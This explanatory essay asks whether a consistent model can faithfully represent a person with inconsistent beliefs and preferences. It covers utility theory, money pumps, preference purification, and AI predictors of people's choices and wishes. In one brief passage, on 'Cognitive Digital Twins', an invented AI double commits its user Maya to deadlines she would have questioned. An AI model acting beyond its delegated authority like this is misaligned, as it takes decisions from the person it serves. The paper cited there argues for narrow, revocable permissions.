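# Inconsistent beliefs and values in people, and whether a consistent model of a person can be faithful

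## What inconsistency is, and what a faithful model of a person would be

A model of a person is a description that lets someone else work out what that person believes, wants or would do. Economists write such models as equations, and psychologists write them as accounts of memory, attention and learning. Relatives rely on a rough mental model when a doctor asks what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Researchers have recently trained AI systems to answer in place of particular people. All these modellers have to deal with people who profess beliefs that cannot all be true and make choices that no single ranking of the options would produce, though scholars dispute how deep this inconsistency is. A modeller can remove the conflicts, keep them, or decide that the person had no settled beliefs or preferences to model.

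A person's *belief system* is all of their beliefs and attitudes, and how these bear on one another. A set of beliefs is *inconsistent* if they cannot all be true, and a set of preferences is inconsistent if no single ranking can contain them all. A single choice, however odd, is never inconsistent on its own.

### Ines and her savings

In an invented case, Ines must leave her savings to her children (K), a hospice (H) or a charity that sends aid abroad (A). When her solicitor asks about them two at a time, she picks K over H, H over A, and A over K. In the same conversation, she says both that every life counts the same and that family comes first.

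Economists usually model preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each option a number such that the person prefers whichever option has the higher number. Write u(K) for the number that belongs to K. Her three choices then require

u(K) > u(H) > u(A) > u(K),

so the number for K would have to exceed itself. No change of scale helps, because the trouble lies in the order of the numbers and not in their size. Ines has a *preference cycle*.

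A modeller can break the cycle by reversing any one of her choices. Reversing "A over K" gives the ranking K, H, A. Reversing "K over H" gives H, A, K, and reversing "H over A" gives A, K, H. Each ranking keeps two of her three choices, but a different person inherits under each, so requiring consistency does not determine who gets the money.

Even careful people can have cyclic preferences like hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a buyer who compares one pair of cars on speed, another on safety and the last on beauty, so the buyer's preferences may form a cycle. Ines may similarly be choosing between K and H based on family, between H and A based on nearness, and between A and K based on the number of lives the money could save.

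The philosopher John Broome would answer that such a person has not described her options fully. If Ines sees leaving money to her children when it could have saved strangers as different from leaving it to them when it could have gone to a hospice, then K is really two options and the cycle disappears. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that if anyone may split options as finely as they like, no sequence of choices will ever count as irrational. He allows a split only where a rational person could care about the difference. Ines's critics and defenders would disagree about whether she could rationally care about this one.

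### Five things that go by one name

Contradiction between beliefs is the strictest kind of inconsistency. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) gave the example that nobody can coherently believe the government should spend more, tax less and improve the balance of its budget. He noted that Americans who wanted more welfare spending also tended to be keener on tax cuts, but those two wishes alone don't contradict each other, since a government can borrow. Likewise, Ines's two sayings, "Every life counts the same" and "family comes first", clash only if we add a further premise, for instance that lives which count the same have an equal claim on her money. She may well reject that premise. She may think that a hospital or a state must count lives equally, but that a mother need not do so when deciding how to use her own savings.

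Her preference cycle is a different kind of problem, because choices are neither true nor false. She could keep these preferences for years without holding a false belief about her children, the hospice or the charity.

Answers can also change with the wording or the occasion. If the solicitor rings on Thursday and Ines now picks H over K, her answer looks inconsistent with Monday's, but she may have changed her mind and held only one view at a time. Change can even be a sign of growing consistency. Converse recounts an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms across a long questionnaire for students. When they answered it again a week later, some answers had changed, and the set as a whole was less contradictory. The Institute for Social Research at the University of Michigan summarises Converse's article as denying that voters hold consistent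 opinions "across issues or over time". Inconsistency across issues and change over time are separate complaints. A change with wording is harder to explain as a change of mind than a change over days, since Ines might give both answers within a minute.

People also say one thing and do another. Suppose Ines tells everyone that family comes first but signs a will in favour of the charity. Whether her preferences conflict depends on what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" theory, popular among economists, a preference is just a disposition to choose, so her signature shows what she prefers, whatever she says. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On their view, Ines can judge that her children have the stronger claim and still fail to act on that judgement.

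Weak constraint is on the list only because people often mistake it for inconsistency. *Constraint* is Converse's word for how well one of a person's attitudes can be predicted from the others. Someone who is conservative on tax and liberal on abortion may surprise a pollster, but the two views don't contradict each other. Converse's best illustration is the Shakers, a celibate religious sect who dressed plainly and kept away from politics. They prized machinery and invented a prototype of the washing machine, though a visitor who knew the Amish would expect them to shun it. Converse thought that constraint comes more from society than from psychology, and more from psychology than from logic, because people pick up from others which opinions go together. A model that changed a Shaker's views to fit the Amish pattern would misrepresent the Shaker without making those views more consistent.

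### Why theorists ask for consistency

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a model of Ines contains both "family comes first" and "family does not come first". The first statement implies that either family comes first or the moon is made of cheese, since an "or" statement needs only one true half. The second statement rules out the half about family, so it follows that the moon is made of cheese. The same two steps can prove any other statement, including every possible forecast of her will.

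Real people do not infer everything from a contradiction, and logicians have built *paraconsistent* logics that do not allow this inference either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Bohr's electrons circled the nucleus without radiating energy, although equations in the same theory required them to radiate it, and nobody used this contradiction to infer arbitrary claims about electrons. Inconsistency may even be reasonable. An author can have good evidence for each claim in her book and good evidence that any long book contains a mistake. She then believes every claim and also believes that they are not all true, and it is hard to say which belief she should give up. The classical proof is therefore an objection to a model that draws unrestricted inferences from everything it contains. A model can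 hold a contradiction safely if it reasons by other rules, or if it never uses the contradictory claims together in an inference.

The classic argument against preference cycles concerns money. Let Ines's will name K, and let a crooked solicitor charge $20 for each change.

| Offer | Why Ines accepts | The will now names | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | K | $0 |
| A in place of K | She prefers A to K | A | $20 |
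| H in place of A | She prefers H to A | H | $40 |
| K in place of H | She prefers K to H | K | $60 |

She now has her original will and $60 less, and the solicitor can start again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Gustafsson describes another, in which a dean sells a new professor three contracts in rotation, at the same price.

The money-pump argument needs two assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. The person's ranking of packages of goods and money must follow her ranking of the goods alone, and each swap she prefers must be worth some amount of money to her. If a woman had cyclic preferences about a bequest but thought it indecent to pay to change it, she could keep those preferences without losing money. Gustafsson replies that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, however small.

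Foresight is a more serious obstacle. If Ines knows all three offers in advance, she can see that accepting H will lead her to buy K back, leaving her with K and $60 poorer. She would rather keep A at a cost of $20, so she stops after one swap, with a will she likes better than her first. Gustafsson therefore redesigns the offers. The solicitor now asks for $20 at the outset to leave K in the will and close the file. If she refuses, he will offer to put in H for nothing, and if she refuses that, A for nothing. Ines reasons backwards:

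- At the last offer she would take A, which she prefers to K.
- Refusing H therefore means getting A, and she prefers H to A, so at the middle offer she would take H.
- Refusing to pay therefore means getting H, and she prefers K to H even with $20 gone. So she pays.

If Ines had turned down all three offers, she would have kept K without paying anything, but her cyclic preferences prevented her from doing so. This is a good reason for her to revise those preferences, but it is not evidence that she lacks them. A modeller who removes the cycle because it could cost her money is describing someone more prudent than Ines.

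Modellers also have a practical motive for assuming consistency, since no utility function can represent inconsistent preferences. A *representation theorem* states which preferences a utility function can represent. For a finite set of options, the preferences must be complete (the person ranks every pair or counts the two as equally good) and transitive (if K is at least as good as H, and H as A, then K is at least as good as A). Ines's preferences are complete but not transitive, so she has no utility function. People who leave some pairs unranked don't have one either.

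Numbers of this sort give only an order. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure how much more a person wants one thing than another. If a consistent version of Ines ranks K, then H, then A, we can set u(K) = 1 and u(A) = 0. If she finds H exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of K and a 1/4 chance of A, then u(H) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. Their theorem requires two more axioms. Continuity requires that some such lottery always matches the middle option. Independence requires that mixing the same extra prize into both sides of a comparison, at the same probability, doesn't change the preference. Leonard Savage went further in 1954 and derived both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among acts with uncertain results.

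In a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, ordinary people break the independence axiom. Many prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. With u($0) = 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. People with both preferences do not seem foolish, and their preferences do not form a cycle, but no assignment of utilities makes them maximise *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their chances.

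Even people who obey every axiom need only act as if they did such arithmetic, according to *Decision Theory*, an article in another encyclopedia.

### Three standards of faithfulness

Acting as if one calculated is different from calculating, and a model can be right about the behaviour and wrong about the mind.

A model has *predictive faithfulness* if it predicts what the person says and does. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. They held a tenth of the participants out of the training and measured the probability Centaur gave to each choice those people made. Centaur did better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. Its average score was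 0.44 against their 0.56 (lower is better), which means it gave a typical choice a probability of about 64% rather than 57%. Centaur bases its predictions on a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, so it falls some way short of modelling a particular person.

A model has *descriptive faithfulness* if it matches how the person's mind is organised. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur fails this test however well it predicts, because it proposes no mechanism of thought. They contrast it with ACT-R, a long-established theory of the mind in the form of a computer program. No serious theory of that kind allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict such people as readily as real ones. Binz and colleagues have some evidence that Centaur is faithful, since their training also brought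 its internal states closer to human brain activity, but Orr and colleagues call the match speculative. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Llama Maverick, a general language model, predicted choices almost as well as Centaur, so the score may reflect statistical skill more than likeness to a mind. Conversely, the specialised models that predicted less well than Centaur do propose mechanisms, some of which may be correct.

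A model has *delegated faithfulness* if it may rightly decide in the person's name. In medicine, the rule for such decisions is that when an adult patient can no longer decide, a surrogate, often a relative, should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides this "substituted judgment" into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral claim, that the surrogate should choose it. Surrogates are poor at answering the factual question. In a review the paper cites, they misjudged patients' end-of-life wishes in a third or more of cases.

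A statistical tool that works from traits such as age and sex might predict a patient's wishes as well as her surrogate does, but critics objected that a correct guess is not enough, because respecting a patient means deciding for her own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose answering this objection with a language model that learns from the patient's own writings and records. An early tool of a similar kind has been up to 70.6% accurate. They would still use the model alongside human surrogates. Most of the experienced surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* supported using such a predictor if it improved accuracy, but wanted to decide how to use it. So a daughter who often guesses wrong would keep her authority to decide, even if a program guessed better.

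Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, using the example of an invented designer, Maya. Her AI double answers her mail and attends minor meetings, but it also commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. They want permission for such a double to be narrow and revocable, so that permission to draft emails does not include permission to accept contracts. In *Habermolt* (2026), an AI agent deliberates for an absent person, who can inspect and correct what it said.

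A good delegate also doesn't have to reproduce its principal word for word. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a representative by whether the group's decision is, on average, as good for each participant as it would have been if the real person had taken part. This doesn't require copying the person's exact phrasing, but closely matching each separate reply may not be enough, because small errors build up over several rounds.

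A bare list of Ines's three answers would predict her perfectly for as long as she repeated them, but it wouldn't explain how she reached them. If she lost the capacity to decide before signing her will, the list wouldn't help whoever had to sign for her, because for each of the three recipients, there is another she prefers.

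## The view that consistent values lie beneath noisy answers

Whoever has to sign for Ines might suppose that one of her three answers was a mistake. People misread questions, tire and lose concentration, so someone with steady values can still give inconsistent answers. If that happened here, a consistent model of Ines is faithful, because it describes what she values and leaves out only her errors. Psychologists who design tests, economists who estimate demand and computer scientists who infer goals from behaviour often assume that inconsistencies are errors of this kind.

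### A true score plus error

Test designers write each answer as

X = T + E,

where X is the answer, T is the person's true score, and E is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to T. The *reliability* of a question is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from T. If nobody's true score changes and the errors on two occasions are unrelated, reliability equals the correlation between the answers on those occasions.

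Errors also hide connections between attitudes. Suppose that answers about welfare and answers about tax correlate at 0.40, and that each question has a reliability of 0.5. Unrelated errors don't change how far the two sets of answers vary together, but here they double the variance of each set, which lowers the correlation. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

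0.40 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

Attitudes that look weakly constrained, in Converse's sense, may therefore be closely connected once the errors are accounted for. Some political scientists have used this argument to defend voters whose answers change between interviews.

The equation is true by definition, because T is defined as the average of the answers a person would give if someone could ask her endlessly and wipe her memory each time. Even a person who answers by tossing a coin has such an average. A reliability of 0.5 doesn't establish the substantive claim, which is that this average is what she values. If half the people in a survey held fixed opinions, evenly divided between yes and no, and the other half guessed at random, their answers on two occasions would also correlate at 0.5.

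### How steady values can produce a cycle

For choices, modellers usually replace the equation with the *logistic choice rule*, also known as the softmax or Boltzmann rule. It gives the probability that a person picks K over H as

P(K over H) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(K) − u(H))/τ)).

Here e is about 2.718, and τ, the "temperature", sets how random her choices are. If K and H have equal utilities, she picks each half the time. The larger the gap between their utilities relative to τ, the more often she picks the better option.

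Give a consistent Ines utilities of 1.0 for K, 0.5 for H and 0 for A, and set τ to 1.

| Her answer | Gap in utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| K over H | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| H over A | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| A over K | −1.0 | 0.269 |

If her errors are independent, she gives all three answers with probability 0.622 × 0.622 × 0.269 = 0.104. So she produces this cycle about one time in ten, although her values contain no cycle. She gives the three answers that match her real ranking only 28% of the time. The solicitor's single conversation is therefore weak evidence that her preferences are cyclic, unless she usually chooses carefully. With τ at 0.1, the same cycle would appear in about one in 22,000 conversations.

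Repetition helps tell the two cases apart. With τ at 1, Ines would show her cycle in three conversations in a row only about once in 900 attempts. Under the rule, the opposite cycle (H over K, A over H, K over A) must also be exactly as likely as hers, because the utility gaps around a cycle always add up to zero (here 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0). If Ines kept producing her own cycle and hardly ever the opposite one, no consistent set of utilities would fit her answers under this rule, at any temperature.

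A modeller can also measure the errors without assuming the logistic rule. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gave each person each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. His "true and error" model holds a person's true preferences fixed within a session, so if someone answers the same question differently during it, one of the answers is an error. Suppose Ines contradicts herself like this 18% of the time. Her error rate is 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If her true ranking were K, H, A, she would show her cycle twice in the same session only about once in 150 sessions. If the cycle were her true preference, she would do so in more than half of sessions. A modeller can therefore test whether the values beneath the noise are consistent instead of assuming it.

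### Removing bias as well as noise

Averaging removes errors that fall equally on both sides, but not biases in one direction. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students received the mug as a gift and then said what price they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Asking more students would not close the gap, and it isn't obvious which figure is the mistake.

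Many behavioural economists respond with what the philosopher Daniel Hausman called *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), who criticise the method in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe it as treating inconsistent choices as mistakes, working out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and taking the result as what she really prefers. Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who advocate "nudging" people towards better choices, ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

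In one version of this view, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to a survey about risky treatments. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed fitting her answers with prospect theory, a model in which people weigh probabilities unevenly and give losses extra weight. The doctor then replaces the uneven weights with the true probabilities, removes the extra weight on losses, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility. If the uneven weights were mistakes, this is the treatment the patient wanted all along.

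In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that biases affect people who face an unfamiliar task, but that with enough incentive and experience their choices come to reflect stable preferences. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had made a similar claim in 1979, that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, points out that they gave no evidence for it. In the experiments that Sugden ran with Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer, violations of expected utility theory often persisted after participants had repeated the tasks for real rewards, sometimes in markets. Practice would be little help to Ines anyway, because only one of her wills will take effect.

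### Is there a rational agent inside?

According to Infante and colleagues, purification assumes that each person contains a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. They object that psychology explains the shell's errors, but nobody explains how the agent reasons or where it gets its consistent preferences. Kahneman had made a similar objection to Plott. People overestimate distances in fog because the visual system treats blur as a sign of distance, and the same mechanism helps them judge distances correctly on clear days. A theory of sight that explained only such errors would be a poor one, and in the same way, consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

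Infante and colleagues test the idea on Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows exactly how fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Unless some formula fixes how much health a given pleasure is worth, he may still be unable to say which is better overall. If he then takes whichever is more prominent, he makes no reasoning error. He could invent a fixed preference to be consistent, but it would tell us nothing about Joe.

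The critics accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, customers who choose a more expensive tariff are presumably making a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. There is no comparable way to rank a mug against money, or a hospice against Ines's children.

Infante and colleagues also doubt that the doctor's method finds any error to correct. A patient who weighs probabilities unevenly chooses as if she had misjudged the chances, but the survey told her the chances, and she would repeat them correctly if asked. They would still let the doctor use the method as *regularisation*, which means forcing untidy data into a form that a model can handle. A study of unemployment does this when it assigns a single address to someone with two homes. The tidy model may help the doctor decide, but the doctor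 shouldn't tell the family that she has discovered what the patient really wanted.

Kahneman rejected this criticism as applied to Thaler and Sunstein. In 2015 emails that Sugden later published, he argued that people often know which of their conflicting answers better expresses their "true self". His example was a theatregoer who has lost either a ticket or its value in cash. In an informal study, people who first considered the lost ticket often said they would not buy another, but said they would buy one when they then considered the lost cash. People asked in the opposite order said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman took this to mean that people trusted their answer about the cash more.

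Kahneman conceded that such judgements sometimes fail. When people saw that their answers had changed depending on whether the same outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost, they were "dumbfounded" and no longer had a preference. The true self he described is therefore incomplete, and he denied that it was rational in the economist's sense. Sugden thought people had settled views about their true selves less often than Kahneman supposed. Neither position supports a complete and consistent model of a person.

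In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) defends purification without assuming an inner agent. He separates procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can then ask what would make a person's attitudes fit together without claiming that some hidden part of her has already worked it out. This answers the psychological objection, but it helps less in Ines's case, because structural rationality doesn't favour any one of the three ways of breaking her cycle over the others.

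### Doing without true preferences

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to keep the coherent part of people's choices without guessing at the preferences behind them. In their scheme, one option is better for a person than another if she never picks the second when the first is available. If she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other when both are available, they leave the two unranked.

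One of their examples has the same structure as Ines's cycle. Suppose the solicitor now offers Ines all three recipients at once, and she picks K.

- K ranks above H, because she never picks H when K is available.
- H ranks above A, because she never picks A when H is available.
- K and A stay unranked, because she picked A from the pair and K from the three.

Only K has nothing ranked above it, so the children inherit. If she had picked H or A from the three, the same reasoning would have favoured that recipient. Without the extra question, the rule reproduces her cycle and gives no answer. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking never contains a cycle if they know what the person would choose from every finite set of options.

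This method yields no conclusion where choices conflict. In a 2016 article, Bernheim considers someone whose lowest acceptable selling price for an object varies between $3 and $5, depending on how the question is framed. He concludes only that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. The more her choices depend on framing, the less a planner who wants to help her can learn from the method.

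The planner could get more answers by discarding choices made in confusion, but this brings back the problem of identifying mistakes. Economists often define mistakes as departures from true preferences and then infer true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes, which is circular. Bernheim instead counts a choice as mistaken when the person misunderstood what she would get. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas. It holds pears, and she would have preferred the apples in the red box. An observer can check for this error without a theory of what Norma really wants. But Ines may understand what the hospice and the charity do, in which case her cycle contains no such mistake.

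Bernheim has continued to defend this kind of economics. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and identifies limitations in Sugden's alternative, which is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people. But Bernheim agrees with the critics about hidden values. He thinks people probably combine their many feelings into an overall judgement only when they need one, so that "true preferences" are at most a useful fiction.

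### Why choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Anyone who purifies preferences has to know which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that nobody can learn this from behaviour alone. They describe a person with a *reward function* R, which scores each action in each situation by how much she values it, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into actions and includes all her habits and biases. Her *policy* π lists what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if p(R) = π.

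For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. So a model could have perfect predictive faithfulness, correctly predicting what Ines would do in every possible situation, and still not rule out any hypothesis about her values.

Three extreme ways of splitting Ines's behaviour into values and planning show how bad this is. All of them predict her three answers exactly.

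| Kind of planner | What Ines values | Why she gives her three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Picking K when the alternative is H, H when it is A, and A when it is K | She always does what she values most |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Avoiding each of those picks | She always does what she values least |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Her habits produce these answers whatever she values |

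A helper who accepted the rational account would leave Ines's choices alone, and one who accepted the anti-rational account would reverse them all. If Ines were indifferent, it wouldn't matter who inherited. The rational account avoids the cycle by treating "A when the alternative is K" as a separate thing to value. This takes Broome's device of splitting options to its limit.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. That is Occam's razor, and it fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Their argument has three steps:

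- Any planner and reward function that fit π also generate it, with one short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
- Short instructions such as "reward whatever π does" turn π into each of the three extreme accounts. These accounts are therefore about as simple as any account can be.
- A sensible account of a person also has to specify how strongly each bias affects her, and when. It would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to shift the prices people will pay for chocolate more than those for wine. This extra detail makes the program longer.

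They prove the first two steps for any programming language in which the instructions are short. The third is a conjecture. They can't formally define a "sensible" account, because such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

Every sensible account also has a mirror image that is about equally simple. Under the logistic rule, changing the signs of τ and all of Ines's utilities leaves every probability the same, since −0.5 divided by −1 equals 0.5 divided by 1. The same probabilities therefore fit an Ines who values K most and usually picks what she values, and one who values A most and usually picks against her own values. Doubling the utilities and τ would also leave the probabilities unchanged, but this would be harmless because it would preserve the ranking. Changing the signs reverses the ranking, and so changes who should inherit.

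Nobody seriously believes in the mirror-image Ines, but ordinary motives can be just as hard to tell apart. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only four tens could beat. She may stay in because she wants the money and has calculated that Bob probably doesn't hold the tens, or because she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot and has inferred from his confidence that he does hold them. Her move is the same either way, but someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which motive she had, provided they knew what each part of it stood for.

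### What extra assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. The theorem doesn't refute the view that steady values lie beneath noisy answers, but anyone who holds that view must rely on such assumptions as well as on observed choices.

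The logistic rule with a positive τ is one such addition. It assumes that people make serious errors less often than minor ones, which rules out the mirror-image Ines. The rule works badly when errors are systematic. If a man smokes every day but wishes he didn't, a modeller using this rule will infer that he loves smoking, and will become more confident in that wrong answer the longer they watch him.

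The theorem also covers what the smoker tells the modeller, because speech is behaviour. His regret seems better evidence of what he wants than his smoking does, but a planner that makes people misreport what they want would fit the same words. To use regret as evidence, we must assume that people tend to regret their mistakes more than their good choices. That assumption is reasonable, but people's judgments of themselves also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions changed what people reported about their values. They also cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Tversky on the Allais gambles, in which some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

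Savage himself gave the inconsistent answers to Allais's problem. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, reversed one of his two preferences and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they find no reason to think that his reflections led him to the only correct way to resolve the inconsistency. He regretted his answers and concluded that something had to change, but what he changed depended on the redescription he happened to choose.

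A more ambitious approach is to learn people's biases from many tasks. If we know what someone wants in some of them, as with electricity tariffs, we can measure how she errs there and allow for the same errors elsewhere. One early attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, started with a planner that was nearly rational apart from noise and adapted it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. This approach would work for Ines only if she errs about her will in the same way as she errs about her electricity bill, and her choices about the will cannot confirm that she does.

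Newer work reports that it can recover values from choices. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people repeatedly choose between two ways of paying themselves and someone else. Using the logistic rule, they estimated that most people give a stranger's payoff some positive weight but weigh their own about nine times as heavily. They also tested the method on 945 simulated pairs, each with a chooser and an observer who tried to infer the chooser's altruism. After 24 rounds, the observers' estimates correlated with the true values at 0.89. But the simulated choosers followed the logistic rule, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumption about error is correct. Stanley and colleagues also warn that if the utility function has no term for altruism, generosity will show up as dislike of inequality. They compared 526 candidate functions to reduce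 this danger, but such a comparison cannot distinguish a value from a habit that produces the same choices.

Response times can provide evidence about preferences that choices alone don't. Suppose Ines picks K over H in 60% of repeated trials. This doesn't prove that she values K more, because frequent small errors towards K and rare large errors towards H could average zero and produce the same 60%. Assume, though, that she answers faster when she leans more strongly one way. If K picks outnumber H picks among the answers given within every time limit, then for any given strength, she leans at least that strongly towards K more often than towards H. Her average leaning therefore favours K, and if her errors average zero, she values K more. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses similar reasoning to identify hidden quantities from two-way answers, and applies the method to the question of whether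 extra income adds less happiness as people grow richer.

Researchers have used the same kind of evidence to test whether the values under the noise are consistent, and the results suggest that they are not always consistent. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) developed a method that allows for both noise and cyclic preferences, and applied it to two datasets. A substantial proportion of the cyclic choices reflected preferences that were themselves cyclic, which no model combining a consistent ranking with noise could explain. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the pattern in Allais's gambles and a related pattern.

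A defender of consistent values can object that quick answers may not mean strong preferences. The link between the two is an assumption about how people choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it as to any other such assumption. But the defender must also make assumptions about how people choose to call Ines's third answer a slip. If she gave that answer repeatedly, and as quickly as the other two, a model that reversed it would probably remove one of her preferences.

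## The view that values are put together when a question is asked

Both readings of Ines's third answer, as a slip or as a real preference, assume that she already preferred either the charity or her children when the solicitor asked. Many psychologists doubt that people always have such preferences. They think people often have *constructed preferences*, which they form while answering rather than retrieve from memory. If Ines had never compared K with A before that conversation, she had no earlier ranking of the two for a modeller to recover, and a consistent model of her would describe a ranking that did not exist.

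In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic quotes a joke that Tversky and Thaler used about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks people are like the third umpire when they decide about jobs, homes, surgery and other important, complex or unfamiliar matters, and that they have no "master list" of values to read from. Writing a will is also a decision of this kind.

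### One pair of bets, two rankings

The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered students pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet (high probability) | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet (large prize) | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

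In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers came from the same values, students would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. They chose the P bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then asked more for the $ bet, which is called a *preference reversal*. When they chose the $ bet, they made the opposite reversal, asking more for the P bet, only 6% of the time.

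The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. Nearly two-thirds of them never described a preference as "slight", and their ratings were just as high when they reversed as when they didn't. A defender of latent values, stable values that lie behind varying answers, therefore can't easily explain the reversals by supposing that the students liked the two bets equally and chose at random.

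In another of the experiments, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before the last one. They still asked more for the $ bet in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the P bet. One student chose the P bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he wanted between 500 and 650 points for the $ bet. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in part, he told Sarah Lichtenstein that he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

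Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to how people set prices. A seller starts from the amount the bet could win and lowers it to account for the odds and the possible loss, but usually not by enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the difference between the two possible losses strongly affected which bet students chose but had no comparable effect on their prices. The ratio of the two prizes affected their prices but had almost no connection with their choices.

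In 1979, the economists Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, and David Grether tested preference reversals in experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws and artefacts, one of which was that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They had economists run the sessions, added financial incentives and let participants say that they had no preference, but the reversals persisted. Slovic also describes a version on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the people who chose the P bet in one pair put a higher price on the $ bet.

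Other researchers eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. If Plott's hypothesis is right, the traders discovered what they had preferred all along. But they may instead have learned a rule for pricing bets, and their final prices are consistent with either explanation.

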